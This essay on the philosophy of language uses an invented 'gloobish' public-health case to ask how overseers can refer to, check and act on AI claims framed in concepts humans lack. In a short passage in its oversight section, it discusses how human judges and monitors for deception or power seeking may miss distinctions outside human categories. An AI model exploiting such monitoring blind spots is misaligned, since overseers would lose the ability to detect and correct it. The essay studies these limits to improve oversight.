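# Referring to and checking facts that only a more capable system can express

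## The question and the ideas it rests on

Deferred reference means referring to something by relying on another speaker's ability to refer to it. Most people who use the word "quark" could not explain what a quark is. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still say that the tree in the yard is an elm, and be right or wrong, because other speakers can tell the two apart. People may come to rely on AI systems in the same way, because a system that finds patterns people have missed may report them in concepts that people lack. The overseer, meaning the person or group who must judge what the system says or does, then has only a word whose reference depends on the system. How much the overseer can do with such a word is a question partly for the philosophy of language and partly for research on overseeing AI.

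In an invented case, a public health agency gives an AI system records from 1,000 districts where lifespans are falling. The system searches for a pattern, flashes a red light at 120 of the districts and calls them "gloobish". It then reports that district 14 is gloobish, and that gloobish districts lose at least two years of life expectancy unless they filter their water. No human word matches "gloobish", and people couldn't define it using the words they have. The agency's overseer has to decide whether to pay for filters.

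The case is adapted from the philosophy of language. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) describes a community whose lifespans are falling for no known reason, and a data-mining system that searches medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic data until it finds a crucial factor. The system identifies some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances. The factor might be a known disease, a new disease that merely lacks a name, or a cause that fits none of the categories people use. "Gloobish" is a word for a cause of this last kind. The red light and the word come from Cappelen and Dever, while the districts, figures and filters are additions. The case also assumes that the system's word means something, which is open to dispute.

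### Five things an overseer might achieve

Faced with the system's report, the overseer might try to do any of the following.

- Refer to the property that the system calls gloobish: pick it out as the thing she is talking about, with or without knowing what it is like.
- Express the claim: produce a sentence or a thought that has that very claim as its content.
- Grasp the concept: understand it well enough to apply it and reason with it unaided, so that she could visit a 1,001st district and say whether it is gloobish.
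- Check whether the claim is true.
- Judge whether it matters, that is, whether it should change what the agency does.

A person can refer to a claim without stating it. A courier with a sealed letter can refer to whatever its first line states, and can bet that it is false or ask the sender about it, without saying what it is. Hofweber (2017), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, makes the same point about facts that no human being could state. People could still say true things about such a fact, including that they cannot state it. He also notes that if someone introduces a name, "Bob", for the content of a sentence, then "Bob is true" holds in exactly the circumstances in which the sentence holds, so anyone with a name for a claim could pass for having expressed it. Hofweber considers this too shallow a way of expressing a claim, and he excludes names for facts and for the contents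 of sentences when he asks what people can express.

Expressing a claim is harder to separate from grasping it, but someone can express a claim without grasping it. A patient whose doctor tells her that her ferritin is low can repeat this to a second doctor, who will take it as a claim about ferritin and act on it, even if the patient has no idea whether ferritin is a vitamin, a hormone or a protein. Hofweber imagines aliens lending humans one of their predicates, "is wallereanesfsa". He suggests that the loan might be enough for representing something without being enough for understanding it.

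Researchers who study the insides of AI models have found a similar gap. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machines' concepts, and they warn that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, separate designation from interpretation. An investigator might locate a pattern of activity inside a language model, refer to it by a set of coordinates alone, measure when it is active and find out what happens when she changes it, without being able to say what distinction it represents.

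Checking a claim does not require grasping it either. An aquarium owner can use a test strip to learn that the water contains nitrite while knowing nothing about nitrite beyond the colour chart on the packet. Some checks are only partial. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can rule out cardiovascular disease but cannot name the disease the patient does have. A person can also grasp a claim perfectly and have no way to check it. Hofweber's example is whether the number of grains of sand on earth on February 18, 1923 was odd or even.

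Knowing whether a fact matters is also different from being able to check it or understand it. The aquarium owner may read the strip correctly without knowing whether that much nitrite will kill the fish. A driver who sees an unfamiliar red light on the dashboard has good reason to pull over before finding out what the light means. Some questions that nobody can settle do not matter. No one will ever learn whether the number of T. rex that ever lived was odd or even, and, as Oxford University Press' *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* remarks, the answer makes no difference.

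The five are not wholly independent, though. Nobody can check a claim without first picking it out somehow. The test strip works only because a chemist who understands the concept of nitrite designed it, and the doctor's patient can rely on the medical profession. No human expert understands "gloobish". If the overseer gets a test for gloobishness, it will have been designed by the system whose claim she is trying to check, or by another system like it.

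### Concepts, propositions and facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts. People use them to sort things, draw inferences, remember and decide. What sort of thing a concept is remains disputed, but here it is enough to distinguish concepts from words and from properties.

People can have a concept without having a single word for it. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian has separate basic words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), while English has only the basic word "blue". English speakers can still say "light blue", so lighter blue is in their conceptual repertoire, which is everything a person can think or say with the concepts they have or could define from them. The system's concept "gloobish" is outside the overseer's repertoire. It is an alien concept, meaning that no human concept, simple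 or compound, matches it.

A property belongs to things in the world, while a concept is something a thinker understands. If the system is right, being gloobish is a property of district 14, and the district would have it even if nobody had built the system. So the overseer might still be able to refer to the property without having the concept, by picking it out in some other way, as the courier picks out the line in the letter.

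A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a person believes, and it is true or false. "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) questions whether any single kind of thing can fill all these roles.

Philosophers disagree about what facts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Facts* (2007) sets out three popular views: a fact is a truth, such as a true proposition; a state of affairs that obtains; or an entity of its own kind, in which objects have properties or stand in relations. The example of district 14 being gloobish makes sense on all three. It is easiest to picture on the last view, because the fact then involves a district and a property but nobody's concepts. If facts are true propositions, and propositions consist of concepts, the fact does need a concept, but that concept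 could be the system's.

### What a word applies to, and what it would apply to

The extension of a word or phrase is the set of things it applies to. Its intension is a rule that fixes what it would apply to in each possible circumstance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) explains the difference with an example from W. V. Quine. If every animal with a heart has kidneys, and every animal with kidneys has a heart, then "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" have the same extension. They still differ in intension, because there could have been an animal with a heart and no kidneys. Someone can also know that all animals with hearts have hearts without having an opinion about their kidneys, so the meaning of these phrases must include more than their extension.

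The intension of "gloobish" is a function *g* that takes a circumstance *w* and a thing *d* and returns true or false. The extension in *w* is the set of all *d* for which *g*(*w*, *d*) is true. If @ is the actual circumstance and the system has made no mistakes, the red light gives the overseer the value of *g*(@, *d*) for each of the 1,000 districts in the study, which is true for 120 and false for 880. It gives her no values for districts outside the study or for circumstances other than @.

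The overseer has 1,000 answers but no rule for working them out. People more often know the rule and not the answer. For example, someone can understand "the tallest man in the world" without knowing who he is, because they know how to work it out from everybody's height.

The difference matters for what the agency does. Suppose the 120 gloobish districts are exactly the ones whose water mains date from before 1950, and the agency replaces the mains in district 14. The district no longer has old mains, but whether it is still gloobish depends on *g*, and the list of 120 does not settle that. If the match with old mains was a coincidence, the agency will have replaced them for nothing. Data on more districts would narrow the possibilities, but Cappelen and Dever allow that people may be unable to work out an alien category's intension from any collection of facts about its extension.

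Even sentences or words with the same intension can differ in meaning. "2 + 2 = 4" and "there are infinitely many prime numbers" are both true in every possible circumstance, so on this account they have the same intension, but a child can believe the first without ever having considered the second. Likewise, an overseer's word could agree with the system's in every possible circumstance, and the overseer and the system could still have different thoughts when they use their words.

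### Two kinds of ignorance

To know a fact, a person must be able to represent it in thought and have good enough evidence that the representation is correct (Hofweber, 2016, *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*). For example, to know that mercury is toxic, a person must first be able to think that mercury is toxic, and then have good enough evidence that it is.

Failure at each task leaves a person ignorant in a different way. Ordinary ignorance is being able to state a question but not answer it. The T. rex question is an extreme case, because the evidence is permanently lost. A person who cannot even state the question has representational ignorance. Hofweber calls this "deep ignorance" when it is permanent and applies to human beings as such. The facts concerned are then ineffable, meaning that no person could express them, even with unlimited time and memory.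 He argues, partly by analogy with what squirrels cannot think, that there probably are such facts.

Representational ignorance need not be permanent, however. Hewitt and colleagues (2025) cite work by Schut and others (2023), who extracted chess concepts new to humans from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters. But people have not always managed to learn such concepts. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and Hewitt and colleagues judged that, as of 2025, people still did not understand whatever general concept lay behind the move.

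More evidence can remedy ordinary ignorance, but it won't let someone know a fact she cannot represent. An overseer who lacks the concept therefore gains little from another thousand pages of district records.

Before the red light flashed, she could not even ask whether district 14 was gloobish. Now she has borrowed the system's word and can say the question aloud. If her word means what the system's word means, she needs evidence, as she would for any ordinary question she can't yet answer. Otherwise, she can say the words but still cannot ask the question.

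### Why oversight depends on this

Developers commonly train AI systems with human judgements. A person compares two outputs and marks the better one, and training makes outputs like it more likely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) states the difficulty that the reward has to reflect human values and intentions even when the task is too complex for people to understand and verify directly. A human judge asked to choose between "District 14 is gloobish" and "District 15 is gloobish" can go only by how each answer sounds, unless she has some outside check. Training on her choices would then favour whatever sounds right.

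Monitoring has the same weakness. Evaluators look for deception, harmful intent or power seeking, and Pierucci and colleagues observe that such tests necessarily use categories that humans can specify. If a model's behaviour depends on a distinction outside those categories, a monitor may miss it. Pierucci and colleagues treat the claim that models contain such distinctions as a hypothesis that still needs empirical work.

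Researchers disagree about how much understanding oversight requires. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They want auditors to question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, without AI assistance, and to halt the work if nobody can explain it. They do not ask those people to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry as a whole understands. Researchers on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor, require less understanding. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an oversight method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning she is assessing.

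The test strip example suggests that Bodkin and colleagues overstate the point, since a person can responsibly act on a result without understanding the chemistry behind it. But she has to know which claim the result bears on and have some reason to trust the strip. Someone who approves "gloobish districts need filters" without meeting either condition has approved only the wording.

Bodkin and colleagues also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Most reviewers today are therefore short of time. More reviewers and longer deadlines would ease that shortage, but they would not help the overseer with district 14.

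## Deciding what kind of gap separates overseer and system

An overseer may be unable to put a system's report in her own terms for several reasons. The claim may be too long for anyone to state, she may lack a word for something it is about, or her language may have no sentence of the right form. She should find out which reason applies before looking for a remedy, because extra time helps with a long claim but not with a missing word.

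In the district 14 case, no human concept matches "gloobish" by stipulation. A real overseer would see only an unfamiliar word and would have no guarantee that it lacks a human equivalent.

### Too long to state, or impossible to state

Hofweber gives the example of the exact distance between every pair of sand grains on earth. With about 10²⁴ grains there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs, so nobody will ever finish stating the distances. But anyone could state the distance for one pair, and the complete fact is just many such statements joined by "and". Hofweber calls a fact like this "de facto ineffable". It isn't strictly ineffable, because someone with enough time and memory could state it.

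Ineffability in this sense is relative to humans, so a fact that is ineffable for people could be easy for some other creature to state. *How to Speak an Alien Language* (Richardson 2026) at one point describes Hofweber's ineffable structure as something that no language of any kind could present, which is a much stronger condition. Hofweber's own definition is the useful one here, since the overseer worries that the system can state something she can't.

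Suppose "gloobish" abbreviated a definition with two million clauses, each about something ordinary such as rents, nitrate levels or the age of the housing. No one would read it all, but the overseer would already have the concepts to express every clause, and therefore the whole definition. She would only need time, colleagues to share the reading, or a procedure in which machines expand the definition and people check small pieces of it.

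Hofweber also sets aside other things people mean when they say that words fail them. Someone who says she can't express how happy she is usually can ("as happy as I have ever been"), but her words don't make the listener feel it. Pictures are a separate matter too. The overseer could photograph district 14, and the photograph might record whatever makes it gloobish, but it would not give her the thought that the district is gloobish.

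### Missing objects, properties and structure

Hofweber uses what he calls the incommunicability test to decide whether a truth is beyond people in principle. He imagines a creature that can represent the truth and has also mastered a human language. If the creature could never communicate the truth to people, however hard it tried, then the truth is beyond them in principle. An AI system that speaks fluent English but uses one word that people can't understand is fairly close to this creature.

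Suppose people lack a way to think about a particular object. On one view, which Hofweber adopts only for illustration, a person can think about a particular object only if something causally connects her to it. Nobody on earth could then think about a star so distant that nothing from it has ever reached the solar system. The creature could solve this by telling people its name for the star. People already refer to Socrates through a long chain of earlier speakers. Hofweber therefore treats every object as available and asks what would still be ineffable.

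Properties are harder to refer to than objects. The creature might offer a name for the property or lend its predicate, and if this works, a missing property is no more of an obstacle than a missing star. Hofweber doesn't settle whether it works, but he points out that if people could refer to any property whatever by naming it, nothing would be ineffable. A teacup in Oslo has the property of being such that district 14 is gloobish if district 14 is gloobish, and lacks it otherwise. By naming properties of this kind, people could turn every fact into a fact about a teacup. Hofweber suggests allowing only some properties, for instance those that one object can have while another object in the same world lacks them. This would rule out the teacup's property, since either everything has it or nothing does.

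The remaining kind of gap is structural. In "the bridge fell because a bolt sheared", the word "because" joins two whole sentences rather than naming an object or ascribing a property to one. Someone whose language had only names and predicates could say that the bridge fell and that a bolt sheared, but not that one happened because of the other, and learning more names would not help. People do have "because", but if simple subject-predicate sentences can't represent everything, it is hard to see why adding the few other forms that people happen to have should be enough. A fact is structurally ineffable if representing it requires a form of representation unavailable to human minds.

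Hofweber thinks that a gap of this kind would certainly survive the test. We can use a borrowed name or predicate because human sentences already have places for names and predicates. If a structure is missing, our sentences lack the right kind of place, so the creature would have nothing to lend us. However, Hofweber cites an unpublished paper in which Krasimira Filcheva argues that structural ineffability is impossible.

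The test is also hard to apply. Children learn "because" from people who already use it, so an overseer who lacks a form of sentence today might only need to be taught it. If a system tries for a week to explain a claim and fails, the overseer knows that a week was not enough, but not whether a longer attempt would work.

### Four arguments that some facts are ineffable

No one can give an example of an ineffable fact, because stating it would show it was not ineffable. Hofweber offers four indirect arguments instead.

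One argument starts from evolution. Human minds developed to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, so there is no reason to expect them to be able to understand all of reality. Hofweber notes that the very small is nothing like the environment they developed in. But physicists have learned to describe the very small. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, distinguish representing something accurately from grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, though perhaps none of them can picture one. Similarly, quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet even physicists find it bewildering. So the argument from evolution makes some limit likely but gives little idea where it lies, and bewilderment is not a sign of having reached it. Vlerick (2017), in *How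 Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, calls it unwarranted to conclude from our biology that parts of the world are closed to us.

Hofweber's argument from analogy is more persuasive. A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can imagine creatures as far beyond us as we are beyond the bee, who could list facts that are ineffable for humans. Those facts would obtain even if the creatures didn't exist. One could object that bees merely carry information and don't have concepts. Hofweber replies that people would still be somewhere on a scale, with no reason to think they are at the top. This reply depends on the scale continuing beyond people. If the step from bees to people was gaining a general-purpose language, there may be no further step of the same size.

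The cardinality argument is that there are more facts than sentences. An alphabet of *k* symbols gives *k*ⁿ strings of length *n*, a finite number, so one could list every possible sentence, shortest first. Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every real number, and for each real number *r* there is the fact that *r* is a real number. People can use words like "this" to express more than one fact with the same sentence, but that hardly helps with real numbers, and one can always start from a larger set. However, these facts all have the same simple form, "*x* is a real number", and people lack only a way to pick out each *x*. Hofweber has already said that missing objects don't count, and he acknowledges later in the paper that on this understanding the argument fails.

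Finally, Hofweber asks why human thought should cover everything. The facts and what people can represent are different things, so an exact match between them would need an explanation. The match would make sense if reality depended on human minds, but electrons existed before people and would have existed without them. Unless there is a better explanation, he thinks we should expect no exact match. At least two people, David Deutsch and Hofweber himself, have tried to supply one.

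The analogy and the missing explanation are reasonable grounds for thinking that some facts are ineffable, but they don't show that any AI system can represent one. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so a model might be no more able to represent an ineffable fact than its overseer is. The overseer would still be at risk even if no facts were ineffable, because an agency that has to decide about water filters this spring can't use a claim that people would need thirty years to understand.

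### Whether an overseer would notice

If there are ineffable facts, it is odd that nobody seems to run into them. Hofweber compares us with a creature that has only the concepts English expresses with words beginning with "b". It would constantly see things it had no concept for. People, by contrast, never open a door and find something they can see but cannot begin to describe, and scientists don't regularly report that a question has an answer nobody could state.

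To explain this, Hofweber imagines that the integers can think and speak. Their language has a name for each integer and signs for addition, subtraction and multiplication. They can ask what 7 × 8 or 8 − 10 is, and they can always state the answer because the integers are closed under these operations, meaning that the result is always another integer. They would naturally conclude that they are all the numbers there are. In fact they live among the rational numbers, with infinitely many fractions between any two of them. Division would reveal this, since 1 ÷ 2 is not an integer, but they have no concept of division.

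Adding, subtracting or multiplying integers always gives another integer. This makes the integers a sub-algebra of the rational numbers, a larger system that also contains fractions. According to Hofweber's sub-algebra hypothesis, the facts people can represent form a similar closed system within a larger set of facts. The cause and explanation of a representable fact are also representable, so ordinary inquiry never leads outside the system. People would go wrong only about reality as a whole. For example, they might find it obvious that everything is material, just as someone who knew only integers might find it obvious that every number is an integer.

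If the sub-algebra hypothesis is true, an overseer would not notice the gap by herself. People who can represent everything will never meet something they can't represent, but people will hardly ever meet such a thing under the sub-algebra hypothesis either. Human experts are therefore nearly as likely never to feel the lack of a concept in one case as in the other, so the fact that they never have is almost no evidence that they have all the concepts there are.

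Unlike people, however, Hofweber's integers have no variables and no words like "some". If they had these, they could ask whether some number added to itself makes 1. They would probably answer no, but they could ask a visitor who knew about fractions. The overseer can likewise ask whether the 120 districts share some factor, without being able to say what it is.

The hypothesis is also in tension with the story of the falling lifespans. The overseer can represent the fact that people in district 14 are dying younger. If the causes of representable facts are always representable, then the cause of these early deaths is too, and if that cause is gloobishness, the fact that district 14 is gloobish is not ineffable. The overseer lacks the concept, but people could represent the fact with enough help. If a system kept finding causes of ordinary events that people couldn't represent with any amount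 of help, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Hofweber bases his support for it on how inquiry has gone so far, but people did nearly all of that inquiry, and they look for causes they can describe.

### The case that nothing is out of reach

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that nobody can make sense of a wholly untranslatable way of thinking. Treating an activity as speech means crediting the speaker with detailed beliefs and intentions, and he doubts that anyone could do this without translating what the speaker says. An intermediary would not help. If a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, told us that he was translating Plutonian, which we can't, we would have to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian. An overseer who asks one AI system to confirm what another's outputs mean would likewise have to wonder whether they had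 understood the first system.

Davidson also argues that an account of truth for a language should specify when each of its sentences is true. For example, "La neige est blanche" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half of that statement translates the French sentence. The overseer has no translation for "District 14 is gloobish", so she can only complete the corresponding statement by repeating the borrowed word. Davidson concludes that we do not understand the idea of a language that is largely true but that we cannot translate.

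Davidson is arguing here against total failure of translation. He allows local failures, such as a predicate in one language whose extension no predicate of another language matches. Speakers can make sense of the mismatch because they agree about most other things. District 14 is a local failure, since the system and the overseer both talk about districts, years and water filters, and only one word causes trouble. Davidson denies that any evidence could force us to blame a difference in concepts rather than a difference in beliefs. If a friend points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, he may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. If the system calls a district gloobish and everyone there lives to 95, the overseer has the same two explanations to choose between.

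In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel replies to Davidson by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They have a language and know many things, but there are truths they can never conceive of. If one of them wondered whether such truths exist, the answer would be yes, even if no one with an adult mind had ever existed. Another who argued, as Davidson does, that the idea makes no sense would be wrong.

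Nagel seems right about what could be the case, while Davidson has a point about what anyone could have evidence for. But Davidson says in passing that he will ignore cases where translation works in only one direction, which are the cases that matter for oversight. The nine-year-olds can't translate everything an adult says, even though the adult can translate everything they say. The adult plainly understands them and keeps getting things right that they get wrong, which is their evidence that they are missing something.

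The physicist David Deutsch reaches a conclusion like Davidson's for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he describes people as universal explainers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and he argues that human minds likewise differ from other possible minds only in speed and memory, which machines can supplement. If he is right, every gap is like the two-million-clause definition, and full coverage has the explanation that Hofweber asked for. But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A clerk with unlimited paper could work through every step of the system's calculation and write "gloobish" beside district 14 without knowing what he had found out about it. Deutsch needs the further claim that people could come to understand whatever such a calculation does, which Hofweber and Nagel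 would dispute.

Boudry and colleagues object that pessimists about human understanding consider only a single unaided brain, though they don't claim that people can understand everything. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or model the climate in their head, but detectors, mathematics and computers let us study both. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though physicists collectively do. Because such aids can be combined in endless ways, Boudry and colleagues want anyone who says that a problem is permanently beyond us to show that no possible combination would bring us closer to solving it. They think that if there is a limit, we will experience it more as diminishing returns from research than as a sudden stop.

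Nobody could meet their demand, since nobody can survey every possible combination of tools, so a pessimist's failure to meet it doesn't show much. But it is good practical advice for an overseer, who should not give up on a concept because one person failed to understand it in one sitting. This advice helps less when the tool is the AI system itself. People and the system together may then be able to represent gloobishness, but still no person can tell whether the system has got it right.

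Hofweber argues for ineffable facts but ends his paper by siding with the view that there are none. His arguments, he says, assume that facts are things that exist whether or not anyone can state them, and he thinks this assumption is probably wrong. A child who wants a unicorn wants something, although there are no unicorns. So "something" and "everything" don't always range over a collection of things. Sometimes they only sum up sentences that the speaker could have used. Hofweber holds that talk about facts works this way, so "Every fact is effable" is short for an enormous conjunction: that snow is white is effable, that mercury is toxic is effable, and so on through every sentence of our language. To allow for objects without names, he adds sentences of the form "*x* is white" for any object *x*. Each part of the conjunction is true, because we have just stated the fact that it mentions.

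Hofweber calls the result conceptual idealism. On this view, electrons don't depend on us, and neither does the truth of statements about them, but the range of true things anyone could say about them does. Superior aliens could build better spaceships, but they could not know facts that are in principle beyond us. Hofweber says the view depends on a largely empirical question about how words like "that" and "everything" work in human languages, and he defends it at length in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023).

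Hofweber denies at some length that this is a trick with the word "everything", though it can look like one. Whether he is right would make little difference to an overseer. He allows that the aliens might surpass us at something that resembles representing facts but isn't quite that. If an AI system did the same, its outputs would still affect what the agency does, and she would still have to decide whether to rely on them.

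### How alien a language could be

Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, distinguishes three grades of alienness in Cappelen and Dever's discussion of AI.

The mildest kind of gap involves odd predicates. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before it. To most people this sounds like two properties stuck together. A system might have a simple word for something equally odd, or so much odder that people could not in practice learn the word. The word would still be a predicate, which combines with a name to make a sentence that is true or false. Eklund reserves "alien" for differences of structure, so predicates like this don't by themselves make a language alien in his sense.

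Agustín Rayo has described a stranger language, whose sentences are true or false but contain no names or predicates. All its symbols belong to a single category, and together they pick out a set of possible circumstances, much as coordinates pick out a place. If human minds could not use such a language, this would be a case of missing structure in Hofweber's sense.

A language without truth conditions would be stranger still. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's outputs might express constraints on probabilities, or rules for updating some unfamiliar kind of score. For example, "Halve your odds on rain" may be good or bad advice, but it isn't true or false. Eklund points out that some philosophers already think moral sentences lack truth conditions, so this alone would not be very exotic, but it would be in sentences that otherwise seem to describe the world.

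It is hard to tell from the outside which of these gaps one faces. "Socrates Plato" looks like a sentence from an alien language, but its speakers could have a convention that two names side by side mean that the first person is the second. Eklund's *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy* describes a similar language, in which a sentence consists of two predicates and is true if equally many things fall under each. That seems to be ordinary predication with the words "equally many" left out.

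Sentences that look like ours can also differ from ours in structure or content. In the same paper, Eklund imagines an explorer back from a distant planet whose inhabitants have successful science and a language with none of our categories of word. They learned when it was appropriate to utter each English sentence, but found it incredible that the world could contain the objects and properties that would make these sentences true. In *Alien Structure*, a review of Eklund's book of the same name, Mahant (2025) adds that if very different sentences can have the same content, then the same sentences could have very different contents, and nobody can observe content directly. A system's perfect grammar therefore doesn't prove that its sentence "district 14 is gloobish" has the structure and content it would have if a person said it. Eklund suggests, as speculation, that deep learning may give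 a model's sentences a different structure from ours because it has no special machinery for language, but he notes that a general learner could also acquire the structure of English.

Richardson doubts that any language can represent what ours can't, because people could stipulate that one of their own words stands for whatever an alien word stands for, and even that it has the same logical form. Richardson admits that such stipulations might be impossible in practice, so an overseer can't rely on them. But Richardson also proposes a different account, on which a language is alien because taking in its content directly, on hearing it, requires mental resources that people don't use to understand human languages. This suggests studying how speakers and hearers process sentences as well as the sentences themselves.

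### Where "gloobish" belongs

"Gloobish" is at the mild end, with "grue". It combines with "district 14" to make a sentence, it is true of some districts and false of others, and it behaves normally in generalisations such as the one about water filters. The patients, birds and weather system in Cappelen and Dever's story are an odd assortment, but the word is true of each of them. Unlike "grue", it has no definition in human terms. The overseer therefore lacks a way to express a property, and borrowing the word might be enough to let her refer to it.

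She could check whether the problem is just length by asking the system to define "gloobish" in familiar terms, first with 50 clauses, then 500, then 5,000, and seeing how well each definition predicts the system's verdicts on districts outside the study. The districts must be new because a list of the 120 district numbers would match every verdict so far without explaining any of them. If the errors fell from 8% to 2% to almost none, "gloobish" would probably be a very long human concept. If they stayed at 8%, it would more likely be an alien one, although the system might also be bad at writing definitions.

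The evidence would look different if the case were further along the scale. If "gloobish" is a predicate, the verdict on district 14 should not change when the overseer calls it "the district north of the river", provided the system knows that these are the same place. "District 14 is gloobish" should also imply that some district is gloobish. If the system's answers broke these rules, she should first suspect that the system was unreliable or that the word contained an unstated comparison. The ordinary English word "tall" contains one, since a tall child need not be a tall person. She would have some reason to think that "gloobish" was not a predicate at all only if the failures were systematic, the system still predicted deaths successfully, and no hidden comparison explained the pattern.

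Repeating a report would be a useful check on whether it lacks truth conditions. Someone who already accepts that district 14 is gloobish learns nothing about the district from hearing it again, whereas an instruction to halve the odds has a further effect each time someone follows it. Suppose the system used "gloobish" like such an instruction, so that two reports about the same district moved its forecasts twice as far as one, even though it did not treat the second as fresh evidence. The overseer might then be wrong to ask whether the report was true, and would do better to ask whether her own forecasts improved when she followed it.

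## Introducing a word by deferring to the system

Suppose the overseer's tests show, as expected, that none of the system's definitions in familiar terms predicts its verdicts on new districts, and that "gloobish" behaves in sentences as a predicate should. She can put the word into an English sentence, but something still has to make it stand for the system's property. Metasemantics is the study of what makes words and mental states mean what they do. People seldom need it. Cappelen and Dever note that we understand the remark that Aristotle was fond of dogs without investigating how his name came down to us. But the usual ways of picking up a word all developed among human beings, and they may not all work when the word comes from a machine.

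### Descriptions, and names made from them

Bertrand Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* (1912) distinguishes knowing a thing by acquaintance, or direct awareness, from knowing it by description. No one alive has met the Man in the Iron Mask, but anyone can think about him as the prisoner who wore the mask. Russell held that people also know many properties only by description. To use a description, a speaker must understand its words, and exactly one thing must fit it.

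The overseer easily understands "the property that the system signals with its red light" because she has seen the light. She doesn't have to trust the system, and the system doesn't have to mean anything by the light. Miners could likewise describe a gas as whatever made their canaries collapse, although canaries have no words for gases. But on Russell's analysis, "the F is G" means that there is exactly one F and it is G. If the light responds to two unrelated properties, neither is *the* property it signals, so the overseer's report about district 14 would be false, and she might never find out.

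In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans stipulated that the name "Julius" was to refer to whoever invented the zip. A speaker still has to know the description to understand the name, but the two differ when we talk about what might have happened. If a Norwegian dentist had invented the zip, he would have been its inventor, but he would not have been Julius. The overseer could introduce "gloobish" in the same way, as a word for whatever property the system signals. But Evans thought that believing Julius was rich is the same state of mind as believing the inventor of the zip was rich. If so, the new word changes what the overseer can say about other circumstances without giving her a new belief about district 14.

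### Chains, experts and corrections

In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that what most names refer to does not depend on descriptions in their users' heads. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If he had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt, these people would still be referring to Gödel when they said "Gödel proved incompleteness", and what they said would be false. On Kripke's account, someone gives a baby a name and other people pick it up, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not have this intention, so they start a new chain of use.

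The overseer can easily do her part, because she heard "gloobish" from the system and intends to use it for the same thing. But something must also have attached the system's word to a property in the first place. There was no naming ceremony, so the system's training, or the way it uses the word, would have to have done this. Cappelen and Dever suggest that if the system's meanings depend on causal contact with other users of its language, people could acquire them just by interacting with it in the right way for a time.

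Speakers can change a word's reference even when they intend to preserve it. Evans's example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what sailors had told him and applied the name to the island it refers to now. If the agency's staff habitually called any run-down district gloobish without consulting the system, their word's reference could change in the same way.

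In a passage that deRosset quotes, Hilary Putnam says that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still applies to elms and not to beeches. Putnam (1973) explains this by a division of linguistic labour. Every community has some words whose criteria only some of its members know, and everyone else's use of these words depends on "structured cooperation" with those members. A speaker who relies on others in this way has to belong to such a community, and Putnam also expected the speaker to have some minimum knowledge, such as that elms are trees.

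In another of his examples, which the teaching notes *Putnam* set out step by step, a planet is just like ours except that "aluminum" is the word for molybdenum there. A man on Earth and his double on the other planet may be in the same psychological state when they use the word, but they are talking about different metals. Similarly, two agencies might buy systems that track different properties but happen to print the same word, "gloobish". Their overseers could have the same thoughts and experiences, and neither could tell by introspection that they were talking about different things.

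Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, find it natural to extend this deference to machines. If botanists can settle what a layperson's word stands for, and a machine's states can have content, then a machine can do so too. The cooperation would be less balanced than with botanists, who can teach an interested layperson to recognise an elm. The machine would at least have to use "gloobish" consistently and judge whether the word applies in doubtful cases people bring to it.

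Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, but comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts that he was mistaken. Burge concludes that the patient had believed, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh. If the same man, with the same bodily history, had lived in a community whose doctors also applied "arthritis" to a condition of the thigh, he would have expressed a different belief with the word, and it might have been true.

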